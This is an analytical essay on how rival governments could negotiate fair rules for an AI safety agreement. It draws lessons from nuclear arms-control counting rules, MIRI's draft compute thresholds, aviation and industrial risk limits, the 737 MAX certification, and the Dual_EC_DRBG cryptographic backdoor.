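| START I, equipped for long-range cruise missiles, among the first 150 | 10 |
| START I, the same aircraft beyond the first 150 | 20 |
| START I, equipped only for other nuclear weapons | 1 |
| Moscow Treaty of 2002, as the United States applied it | Weapons on board or in the base's stores |
| New START | 1 |

New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement*, a critical commentary, noted that the United States had 44 nuclear-capable B-52s and 16 B-2s. With 20 weapons on each B-52 and 16 on each B-2, these bombers could carry 1,136 weapons. START I would have counted them as 456 weapons if all the B-52s were equipped for cruise missiles, while New START counted them as 60. The 1,136 figure is a maximum, and the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* estimated that American bomber bases held 300 weapons or fewer.

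The New START rule was identical for both countries but helped Russia more. Kristensen (2010), who tracks nuclear arsenals for the same federation, applied it to the forces of the time. About 2,100 American warheads would have counted as 1,650, and about 2,600 Russian ones as 1,740. The rule left about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads uncounted, more than all other nuclear states had combined.

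Twenty years earlier, a discount for bombers had mattered more to the United States. In the official data for 1990, bombers accounted for 2,353 of the American warheads counted under START I but only 855 of the Soviet ones. Washington's counting rule under the Moscow Treaty helps to explain the change. It included weapons stored at bomber bases, so the United States moved many of them to central storage, where they did not count. By 2010, fewer American weapons remained at the bases, so New START's discount left fewer uncounted.

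Counting rules can also overcount. New START initially counted 144 American bombers, but only about 60 of them had nuclear missions. The others were "phantom" bombers, which counted because they still carried some nuclear equipment. Inspectors could see the equipment, but they couldn't verify an aircraft's mission without war plans that no government would show them.

### After New START

New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (Russia warns of a dangerous gap) reports that Russia also offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Moscow says it got no answer.

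Washington wants a new treaty to count China's weapons, while Moscow says it cannot ignore the British and French arsenals. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* reported that China has just over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States are each thought to have more than 5,000. Setting the same ceiling for all three at the American and Russian level would leave China free to build thousands more. Cutting all three arsenals by the same percentage would keep China far behind permanently.

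When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They announced no arms control talks. China has consistently rejected three-way reductions, saying its arsenal is much smaller.

### Ships, ranges and soldiers

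The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons of "standard displacement". This was the weight of a ship ready for sea, with its crew, guns, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Leaving out fuel gave each ship one fixed figure, although the weight on board changed every day. It also suited navies that sailed long distances. An American battleship might have to cross the Pacific, while an Italian one could expect to fight in the Mediterranean. If the first needed 6,000 tons of fuel and the second 3,000, a limit that included fuel would have left the American designers 3,000 tons less for armour, guns and engines. (The fuel figures are only illustrative.)

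In the SALT negotiations, which began in 1969, the superpowers disagreed over how to define "strategic". Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover any nuclear weapon that could hit the other country from where it was based. This would have included American aircraft in Europe and on carriers, but not the Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, because they could not reach the United States. The Americans preferred a definition based on intercontinental range, which left those aircraft out. The 1972 agreement avoided the question by freezing the number of missile launchers.

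START I did not define "strategic" either. The Soviet Union again proposed to count the American aircraft and the United States again refused, so the treaty listed the types of weapon it limited. This worked for existing weapons but less well for future ones. If the parties disagreed about whether a new kind of weapon was strategic, they had to discuss it in a joint commission, but the side that had built it could deploy it in the meantime.

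NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna from 1973 to 1989 over troop reductions in central Europe without agreeing on how many soldiers the Pact had there. In 1976 the Pact gave a figure of about 805,000 ground troops, some 150,000 fewer than NATO's estimate. NATO wanted each alliance to reduce its ground troops to 700,000. The Pact would have had to withdraw about 105,000 soldiers by its own figures and about 255,000 by NATO's. Part of the gap may have come from different views about whom to count, such as soldiers who did construction work. Later negotiators turned to tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment, which are easier to count, and reached a treaty in 1990.

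The parties to the naval and SALT disputes disagreed about what to count, but they knew roughly which ships and aircraft existed. The parties in Vienna also disagreed about the facts, so they could not tell how unequal the proposed ceiling was. A and B would be in a similar position if they limited training runs without either knowing how many chips the other had.

### Why governments accept lopsided rules

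Sometimes a lopsided rule is the only one the parties can check. According to the Arms Control Association, neither the United States nor Russia normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so counting actual loads would have given a total near zero. American officials say the United States wanted to count real bomber weapons, but Russia would not let inspectors into the storage bunkers at its bases. The negotiators settled on counting one warhead per bomber, which satellites and inspectors could verify.

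This explains why New START had an arbitrary number but not why it was so low. Kristensen asked why the negotiators had not chosen 10, as in START I, or 12, which was about the average capacity. Either would have been just as easy to verify. When a journalist asked the responsible American official why, she avoided the question.

Each government got something it wanted, which better explains the low number. Kristensen thought the bomber rule helped Russia keep some parity in warheads. The United States got a high limit on missiles and bombers, so it could keep many partly loaded missiles and add warheads later. The naval powers made a similar trade in 1922. Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one, partly because both countries promised not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands.

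Such trades make it misleading to judge a clause by itself. The official commentary gives these figures for START I:

| What the treaty limited | United States, 1990 | Cut | Soviet Union, 1990 | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers | 2,246 | 29% | 2,500 | 36% |
| Counted warheads | 10,563 | 43% | 10,271 | 42% |
| Counted warheads on missiles | 8,210 | 40% | 9,416 | 48% |
| Heavy land-based missiles | 0 | None | 308 | 50% |
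| Total weight the missiles could carry | 2,361 t | None | 6,626 t | 46% |

The limit on weight was 3,600 tonnes for both countries, which would have allowed the United States to add more than 1,200 tonnes but required the Soviet Union to give up more than 3,000. The clause on heavy missiles applied to both but affected only the Soviet Union, since the United States had none. The cuts in warheads were nevertheless almost equal.

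Governments may also want a rule to favour weapons they consider less dangerous. A bomber takes hours to reach its target and can turn back, so it is less suited to a surprise attack than a missile that arrives in half an hour. START I counted bomber weapons at a discount. It also limited each side to 6,000 counted warheads, with at most 4,900 on missiles, so a country that wanted its full allowance had to assign at least 1,100 to bombers.

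The same argument is much weaker for New START, which had no separate limit for missile warheads. A government could use the allowance it saved on bombers to put more warheads on fast missiles. The treaty's defenders could point out, as Steven Pifer did in a passage quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that START I had also undercounted bomber weapons.

### The thresholds in MIRI's draft agreement

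The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, has drafted an agreement with counting rules for AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the number of arithmetical operations that developers use to train a model:

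| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training, so they limit the number of training operations, which is easier to define and measure. They chose 10²⁴ because they expect models trained below it with mid-2025 methods to be safe, and because nobody knows where the danger begins. It is slightly lower than the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they describe as near the state of the art. The lower threshold of 10²² is meant to exempt hobbyists. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would take around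 a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

START and MIRI's draft both treat some things as true for counting purposes. START counted every deployed launcher as containing a missile, even when it was empty. MIRI's draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Both rules relieve inspectors of having to prove something they rarely could, although the second could make a careless developer a suspected threat to humanity.

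The thresholds would also need frequent revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. By late 2026, a training run at the limit might achieve what took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in mid-2025, so some of the safety margin has probably gone already. Scher and colleagues want to stop this trend by restricting research on better training methods.

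The draft appears to disadvantage the United States most, and the loss of the American technological lead is among its acknowledged drawbacks. But it lets countries keep using models they already have. Suppose government A's best model took 10²⁶ operations to train and B's took 4 × 10²⁴. A limit of 10²⁴ cuts A's largest permitted run to a hundredth of its former size and B's to a quarter. A can still use its old model, though, and B may not train one as capable. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, B could match A's model within the limit after a little over four years. If the research ban worked, B could not catch up. A might therefore support the ban to protect its lead, even if it cared little about safety.

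This calculation wrongly treats the number of operations as a complete measure of ability, and the threefold improvement is an average. It still shows that A gives up the chance to extend its lead, which is a smaller loss than losing the lead itself.

American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every run above 10²², and either could refuse. The United States and China could each retaliate against an unreasonable refusal, but other countries could not. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version from If Anyone Builds It, has the same thresholds but gives the decisions to an international agency. The agency's 15-member council, which would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, could authorise an exception with two-thirds of the votes. If the agency did not respond to a request within 30 days, the run could usually go ahead.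 Smaller states would find the same thresholds much easier to accept under these rules.

### Military systems, open weights and political content

An AI specification that exempted military systems would favour a country with large military AI projects over one whose best AI is civilian. The exemption would help most where the government can order companies to move their work under military control. MIRI's draft allows exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, but does not name military systems among its examples.

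Such an exemption could also make other clauses impossible to verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes military limits among the rules that states could eventually check by establishing which models, data and code ran on large groups of chips. If military computing centres were closed to inspectors, as the Russian bunkers were, inspectors could not tell whether a training run inside was exempt or prohibited. The exemption would therefore have to cover particular uses and leave the centres open to some form of confidential inspection.

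A ban on open weights would stop developers from publishing the numbers that make up a trained model for anyone to download and run. It would hurt a country more if its companies use free models to win customers abroad. At present, it would probably hurt China more than the United States, whose leading companies mostly sell access to models on their own computers. But countries with no strong AI developers could lose even more, since they would come to depend on foreign suppliers who can cut them off.

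The definition of harm could be the hardest clause to make fair to both sides. If it covered political content, such as criticism that a government considers a threat to public order, companies in a country with free speech would have to block lawful opinions or fail the specification. If it left political content out, a government that censors such material could still do so under its own laws. But it might have to accept as safe foreign systems that answer questions it wants suppressed, especially if the agreement gave certified systems access to its market.

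A and B could avoid much of this dispute by doing what the START negotiators did with "strategic". They could list specific outcomes, such as deaths from an engineered pathogen, and leave political content to national law. The list would be incomplete, so they would also need to decide whether developers may release a system while a joint commission discusses a new kind of harm. START's rule that deployment can continue would be a poor model for systems that might do irreversible damage.

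### Estimating the costs before signing

A and B could test each clause by estimating the burden it would place on each of them on the first day, and again after each had adapted in the easiest way the text allows. Under the rule for DNA laboratories, A bears the whole burden at first. It could then split its laboratory into six, each filling fewer than 10,000 orders. After that, the rule would place almost no burden on either country and make neither safer. A better rule would count each country's total orders.

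The likely adaptations to the AI clauses are as follows:

| Clause | Cheapest adaptation | Who still bears a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training operations | Use existing models and improve training methods | Countries without strong models, especially if research is restricted |
| Military exemption | Move civilian projects under military control | Countries whose laws or companies prevent this |
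| Ban on open weights | Sell access instead | Countries that relied on free models |
| Harm includes political content | Make separate versions for different countries, if the text allows | Countries that protect political speech, if it does not |
| Harm leaves out political content | Filter foreign systems at home | Governments that censor, if they must admit certified systems unchanged |

If a counting rule burdens the two sides unequally only at first, allowing more time to comply may solve the problem. START I, for example, allowed seven years for its reductions, in three stages. If the burdens remain unequal after both sides have adapted, the more burdened side will want a concession in another clause. If the rule burdens neither side, the negotiators should check whether it still prevents the harm they had in mind. Baker and colleagues similarly warn that states could verify a limit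 on training operations perfectly without knowing whether it reduces the danger.

The estimates would be disputed, because each government has a reason to exaggerate its own burden when bargaining. A and B could each estimate both sides' burdens and publish their assumptions. They should also repeat the estimates at fixed intervals, since the bomber discount mattered more to Washington in 1990 but left more Russian warheads than American ones uncounted by 2010.

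## Agreeing on how small a probability is small enough

Even if governments A and B agreed on a world model, a definition of harm and fair counting rules, they would still have to choose a maximum acceptable probability of harm. Their limit for the DNA laboratory, 1 in 10,000 a year, is invented, but regulators have been setting real limits since the 1960s. Their limits for airliners have largely converged, while those for chemical plants differ widely, even between close allies.

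### One in a billion flight hours

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, gives a limit for each kind of failure in an airliner's systems. The worse the effect, the lower the limit:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
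| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total was impractical, so the officials assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the total.

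The officials required new aircraft designs to be at least as safe as existing aviation, without asking passengers what risk they would accept. The normal level of risk can change a good deal as engineering improves. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4 per cent per decade more recently.

The FAA adopted the British scheme in 1982 and aligned it with Europe's rules later that decade. Its terms now match those of EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, and China modelled its rulebook closely on the American one. Manufacturers had a strong interest in common rules because they want to sell one design everywhere.

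The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely, and applicants must justify their data and assumptions. If experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough for the design to be approved.

Experience can almost never confirm such a figure, though. Global Times' *C919's average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320's level* (2026) reports that China's 43 C919 airliners fly an average of about 6.5 hours a day. At that rate, the fleet flies roughly 100,000 hours a year and would need about 10,000 years to reach a billion. Regulators therefore have to rely on analysis, and when an aircraft comes from another country, they also have to decide whose analysis to trust.

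### The European review of the C919

China certified the C919 airliner in 2022, and it has carried passengers since 2023. That was not enough to sell it widely abroad. According to Business Recorder, most countries require their airlines to fly models that a major regulator such as EASA or the FAA has approved.

In 2025, EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, said the agency should certify the aircraft "within three to six years" (Jennings and Xu, 2025). EASA had been working with the manufacturer, COMAC, for about four years, but still had to validate the design and components and carry out test flights. Guillermet had no doubt that COMAC would succeed, but Aviacionline's *Paciencia, COMAC* reports that he thought China lacked industrial maturity in building aircraft.

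The review has since reached flight testing, the third of EASA's four stages, and the reviewers have found software problems that need only minor fixes, according to unnamed sources in HK01's *挑戰波音空巴 中國商飛C919獲歐洲試飛肯定* (Challenging Boeing and Airbus, COMAC's C919 wins praise in European test flights). In July, *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) reported that the test flights were nearly over but the certification date was still unclear. In November, *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026) still described Western approval as a multi-year process.

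ChinaTravelNews' *EU to certify China's C919 in 3-6 years* (2025) calls the timetable "a tactical delay". The European Union has a motive, since the C919 competes with the Airbus A320. But a first review of a large airliner from a new manufacturer would be slow anyway, and the public evidence does not show how much of the delay, if any, is political. Guillermet's stated reasons concerned the design, the components and the factory, and a shared probability target cannot settle questions about any of these.

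COMAC can expand abroad to some extent without European certification. Air China began flying the C919 to Mongolia in August 2026, and Nigeria has considered certifying it. But an executive of Malaysia Airlines' parent company said Western certification would improve the aircraft's prospects (Chen, 2026, *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred*).

If A and B agreed only on a threshold of 1 in 10,000, B could spend years reviewing A's laboratory without ever rejecting it. They should therefore also agree on what evidence A must hand over, how long B may take to examine it and what happens when the time runs out.

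### The assumed pilots of the 737 MAX

EASA has good reason to examine the basis for another regulator's approval. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX under the shared method, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new software function, MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by American accident investigators at the NTSB, describes how Boeing classed the danger of MCAS activating by mistake as "major". Safety rules allow a major failure to be up to 10,000 times as frequent as a catastrophic one.

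This classification depended on Boeing's assumption, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would quickly recognise the unwanted movement, counteract it and, if it continued, follow a known procedure. Boeing's simulator tests of the hazard reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser on the tail. In the accidents, a faulty sensor reading also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. On the Lion Air flight in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes while the crew fought it. On the same aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely.

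The assumption about pilots determined which limit Boeing had to meet, so better arithmetic would not have exposed the problem. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew error. If warnings seem recognisable and the workload reasonable, analysts can count the pilots' response as successful, which in effect assigns zero probability to the pilots failing. The 2024 guidance keeps this approach but adds that manufacturers should verify that crews will recognise the warnings and can act in time.

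A world model for AI will contain similar assumptions, such as how fast an operator notices a bad decision. A and B should list every point where their model relies on a person doing the right thing, and test whether people do it in realistically confusing conditions.

China and the United States also reacted differently to the 737 MAX crashes despite their shared target, with China grounding the aircraft two days earlier. The FAA later let foreign regulators, including China's, examine how it had certified the flight controls, through the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Rivals can therefore review one another's safety evidence, though in this case they did so only after the accidents.

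### British and Dutch limits for large accidents

Aviation's categories treat the loss of a small airliner and a large one alike. A societal risk curve separates them by limiting the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N people or more. Usually the limit has the form

F = C / Nᵃ

where C sets how strict it is overall and a sets how fast it tightens as accidents get larger.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive said in 2001 that it regards an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts commonly extend this single point to a line that limits the yearly frequency of accidents killing N or more people to C/N^a, with a = 1 and C = 0.01. The traditional Dutch guide value for hazardous sites uses a = 2 and C = 0.001, starting at ten deaths.

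The table compares both with an invented chemical plant:

| Deaths | The plant, per year | British line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

At every point, the plant is at least 100 times safer than the British line requires. It meets the Dutch value for accidents with ten or more deaths, but its risk is ten times the Dutch value at 100 deaths and fifty times at 1,000.

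On a chart with logarithmic axes, both limits are straight lines, and the Dutch one falls twice as steeply. Under the British limit, one accident that kills 100 people is about as bad as ten that kill ten each. Under the Dutch limit, it is about as bad as a hundred accidents that kill ten each, so large accidents get extra weight beyond their death tolls. One argument for this extra weight is that a large accident may overwhelm hospitals or destroy a whole community. The arguments against it are that each victim loses just as much in a small accident, and that money spent on preventing rare disasters might save more lives elsewhere.

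The two countries are closer in practice than the table suggests. Below the British line, operators must still reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, while Dutch authorities could approve a plant above their value if they gave reasons. But two friendly neighbours with similar industries chose different slopes, and they had little need to agree because a chemical plant stays in one country. A and B's limit of 1 in 10,000 happens to match the British line for accidents with 100 or more deaths. It would be too lax by either country's standard for outbreaks that could kill thousands.

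Neither line suits a catastrophe that could kill everyone, because no scientific argument is reliable enough to show that a probability is as low as the lines would require. For eight billion deaths, the British formula would allow a yearly probability of about 10⁻¹², and the Dutch one about 2 × 10⁻²³.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion gives the probability only on the condition that its argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

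P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument looks excellent and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that harm would be unlikely even then, again 1 in 1,000. The calculation is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

The result is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Lowering the claimed probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would make almost no difference.

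The chance of a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, though most were small.

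Flaws can occur in the theory, the model or the calculation. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout from the test irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died.

Risk calculations for particle colliders come closer to a safety guarantee. Before an American collider opened, physicists calculated that its chance of destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion a year, partly because natural cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying it. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it appears, because observers can exist only on a planet that has survived. Their corrected analysis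 gave an even lower risk, under 1 in a trillion a year.

This episode supports Ord and colleagues only in part. Experts did miss a flaw in an important argument, but the conclusion survived. The chance of harm if an argument is flawed matters as much as the chance of a flaw, and there is usually hardly any evidence about how likely that harm is. Anyone who assumes it is likely can make nearly any new technology look unacceptable. Ord's group reply that there must be a plausible mechanism for harm, so their argument gives no reason to forbid dropping a pencil. But rival governments could easily disagree about which mechanisms are plausible.

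Quoting an even smaller number does not solve the problem. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. An estimate that small depends entirely on whether the argument behind it is right.

A second, independent argument helps far more. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other figures unchanged, the total falls from 10⁻⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Ord and his co-authors also recommend that one team assess a risk as objectively as it can while a second team of devil's advocates tries to demonstrate a danger. The two teams then repeatedly criticise each other's work. Rival governments would play devil's advocate to each other without being asked. But if A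 and B merged their models into one, they would lose part of this protection, because one mistake could mislead both. It would be wise to keep the two original models as a check, and to make sure that the same AI did not write both.

Dalrymple's (1 − ε)ⁿ rule, where ε is the chance that the model is wrong at each of n steps, applies the same caution to a running system. It is stricter than the formula above because it assumes that any error in the model leads to harm. It is also very demanding for a busy system. If an AI screens 50,000 orders a year, keeping the chance of any model error that year below 1 in 10,000 requires ε to be at most 2 in a billion per order. Aviation's figure is about as small, but it is supported by decades of data on how parts fail.

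### Thresholds for AI

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung examined whether AI developers should state how much risk is too much. Under such a threshold, for example, a system must not raise the likelihood of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a set number of percentage points. They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards once a system can do something dangerous, but thought risk estimates too unreliable to decide individual cases. They advised developers to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They thought regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk.

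Most later rules specify the size of the harm (N on a societal risk curve) but not its probability (F). California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 starts much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The European Union's code of practice of July 2025 asks developers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk.

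In 2025 Tegmark and three of his students proposed that developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a very powerful AI. They named it after Arthur Compton, a physicist who considered whether the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decision-makers must often work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice, and that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If so, A and B need not start by justifying a limit of 1 in a billion. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would already be strict compared with the risks many researchers think developers are running, and the governments would have a better chance of showing whether a system met it.

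### Whose risk, and how much in total

A probability limit is incomplete without a period and a number of systems. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year amounts to about 1 per cent over a century. If a thousand systems each just meet it and fail independently, the chance that at least one causes an outbreak is nearly 10 per cent a year. A limit per system therefore allows more total risk to the government that runs more systems, while a limit per country forces that government to make each one safer. The Concorde officials avoided this problem by setting the total first and then dividing it. A and B could do the same, though they would have to bargain over the shares.

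The two governments would also have to decide whose deaths count. If the limit covered only deaths among A's own citizens, A could place its riskiest systems where accidents would mainly hurt others. Counting everyone equally would remove the incentive to do this, but A's voters may resent paying for the safety of a rival's population.

Consent is even harder, because B cannot keep out an epidemic that starts in A, whereas airline passengers choose to fly and a government that distrusts the C919 can keep it out of its airspace. A's own regulator therefore cannot reasonably accept the risk of an epidemic for both countries. The Large Hadron Collider raised the same difficulty, because about 20 European states ran it but the feared accident would have killed everyone. Ord's group calculated that if the world would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the experiment, the probability of disaster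 had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. They chose 1,000 only as an illustration, and nobody had the authority to choose the real figure.

A and B could each set their own limit on the probability of harm confined to their own territory, and negotiate a joint limit for harm that crosses borders. Other countries would bear much of the cross-border risk without having signed the agreement. A and B would need to give those countries a say in the joint limit, or choose one they could defend to a country that gains nothing from the laboratory.

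## Dual_EC_DRBG and the risk of a compromised shared standard

Governments A and B could read every line of a shared world model and still miss a choice whose effect only its author understands. A well-documented example comes from cryptography, where three standards bodies adopted Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator from the US National Security Agency (NSA), between 2005 and 2007. The NSA protects American communications but also intercepts foreign ones, and it probably had a secret way to predict the generator's output.

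Encryption needs random numbers because anyone who can predict them can work out the secret keys. Computers usually start with a little true randomness and use a generator to stretch it into a long series of numbers. The generator keeps a secret number, its internal state, from which it calculates each output and the next state. Some outputs are sent unencrypted over the internet, which is safe only if nobody can work back from an output to the state.

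### Two points on a curve

The standard specifies an elliptic curve, a set of points whose coordinates satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, in arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime number. It also specifies two points on the curve, P and Q. A computer can quickly multiply a point by a whole number, but nobody has published a practical way to start from the result and find the number. If the state is s, the generator calculates

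output = x(sQ)

next state = x(sP)

where x( ) means the point's first coordinate. It drops 16 bits of each output before releasing it.

The curve has a prime number of points, so there is always some number d for which P = dQ. Someone who knows d and sees an output can reconstruct the point sQ and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, and anyone who knows it can compute every later output. Each output omits only 16 bits of the point's coordinate, so an attacker has at most 65,536 possibilities to try. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, tested the attack with a Q they had chosen themselves, and 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state in every test.

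As an example with ordinary numbers, let Q be 5 and P be 15, so that d is 3. If the state is 4, the output is 20 and the next state is 60. Anyone who knows d can multiply the output by 3 to get the next state. With ordinary numbers, anyone can also find d by dividing 15 by 5, but there is no practical way to do this division on the curve.

A designer who makes Q by multiplying P by a secret number can easily calculate d. If the designer instead derives Q from a published starting value by a suitable public procedure, nobody knows d. Points made by either method look alike, so inspecting P and Q does not reveal whether anyone knows d.

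### From the NSA to an international standard

In 2003 Dual_EC_DRBG entered a draft American National Standards Institute (ANSI) standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had its own draft without the algorithm, which 19 of the 24 voting countries approved that year. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reports that only the United States objected to the whole document. The United States attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC_DRBG and both of its elliptic-curve points. ISO published a standard containing the algorithm in 2005.

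The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for American civilian agencies, was preparing its own version. In October 2004, NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was essentially the public counterpart of a random private key. He wrote that there was a more neutral way to generate it, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

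Members of the ANSI committee learned of the possible back door in 2005. The NSA answered that it had generated the points in a "secure, classified way" and that existing devices already used them. NIST added instructions for generating other points but recommended against using them, and its testing scheme certified only products that used the NSA's points.

Outside researchers found another defect in 2006, a slight bias in the output. Dropping more bits would have fixed this and closed the back door. Edward Felten, one of seven outside experts who later reviewed the affair for NIST (2014), found that the NSA had said no fix was necessary. NIST accepted the NSA's answer, partly because it had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time, and published its standard in June 2006.

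Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft made the back door widely known at a conference in August 2007. They said that outsiders did not know how the designers had chosen Q, but they did not accuse NIST of putting the back door there deliberately. They suggested dropping more bits or generating a new Q for each use. NIST kept the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number.

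In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. By then more than 50 certified cryptographic modules included Dual_EC_DRBG, though many probably never used it. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. When researchers put points with a known d into two versions of that product, a small computing cluster broke a connection within three seconds for one and in about an hour for the other.

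NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG within days of the first reports. In April 2014, it removed the algorithm from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). The removal became final in June 2015.

### The evidence about intent

The NSA supplied the algorithm and the points, and anyone who knew d could exploit them. Nobody has published d, so there is no direct public proof that the NSA kept it. *The New York Times* wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered the weakness. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) goes further and says the leaks confirmed a deliberate back door.

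The NSA's conduct supports this inference. The agency discouraged a neutral choice of Q and opposed the repair that would have closed the back door. The 2006 version of the standard let programs mix new data into the state, which often blocked the attack. A March 2007 revision added a step that made the attack work again. The official reason for this step was to limit the damage if someone stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have done this better.

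Richard George, a retired senior NSA official, said in 2014 that the agency wanted the algorithm for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and was happy for others to use different points. This innocent explanation might explain why the NSA wanted to keep the points in the standard, but not the payment to RSA. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

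A standards body could have rejected the algorithm without settling whether anyone intended a back door. NIST staff told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether they thought the algorithm had a back door, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. Felten added that even if NIST had been right to trust the NSA, the possibility of a back door would have discouraged others from adopting the standard. Rival governments have even more reason to ask the second question, because they can check what a model allows but not what its author intended.

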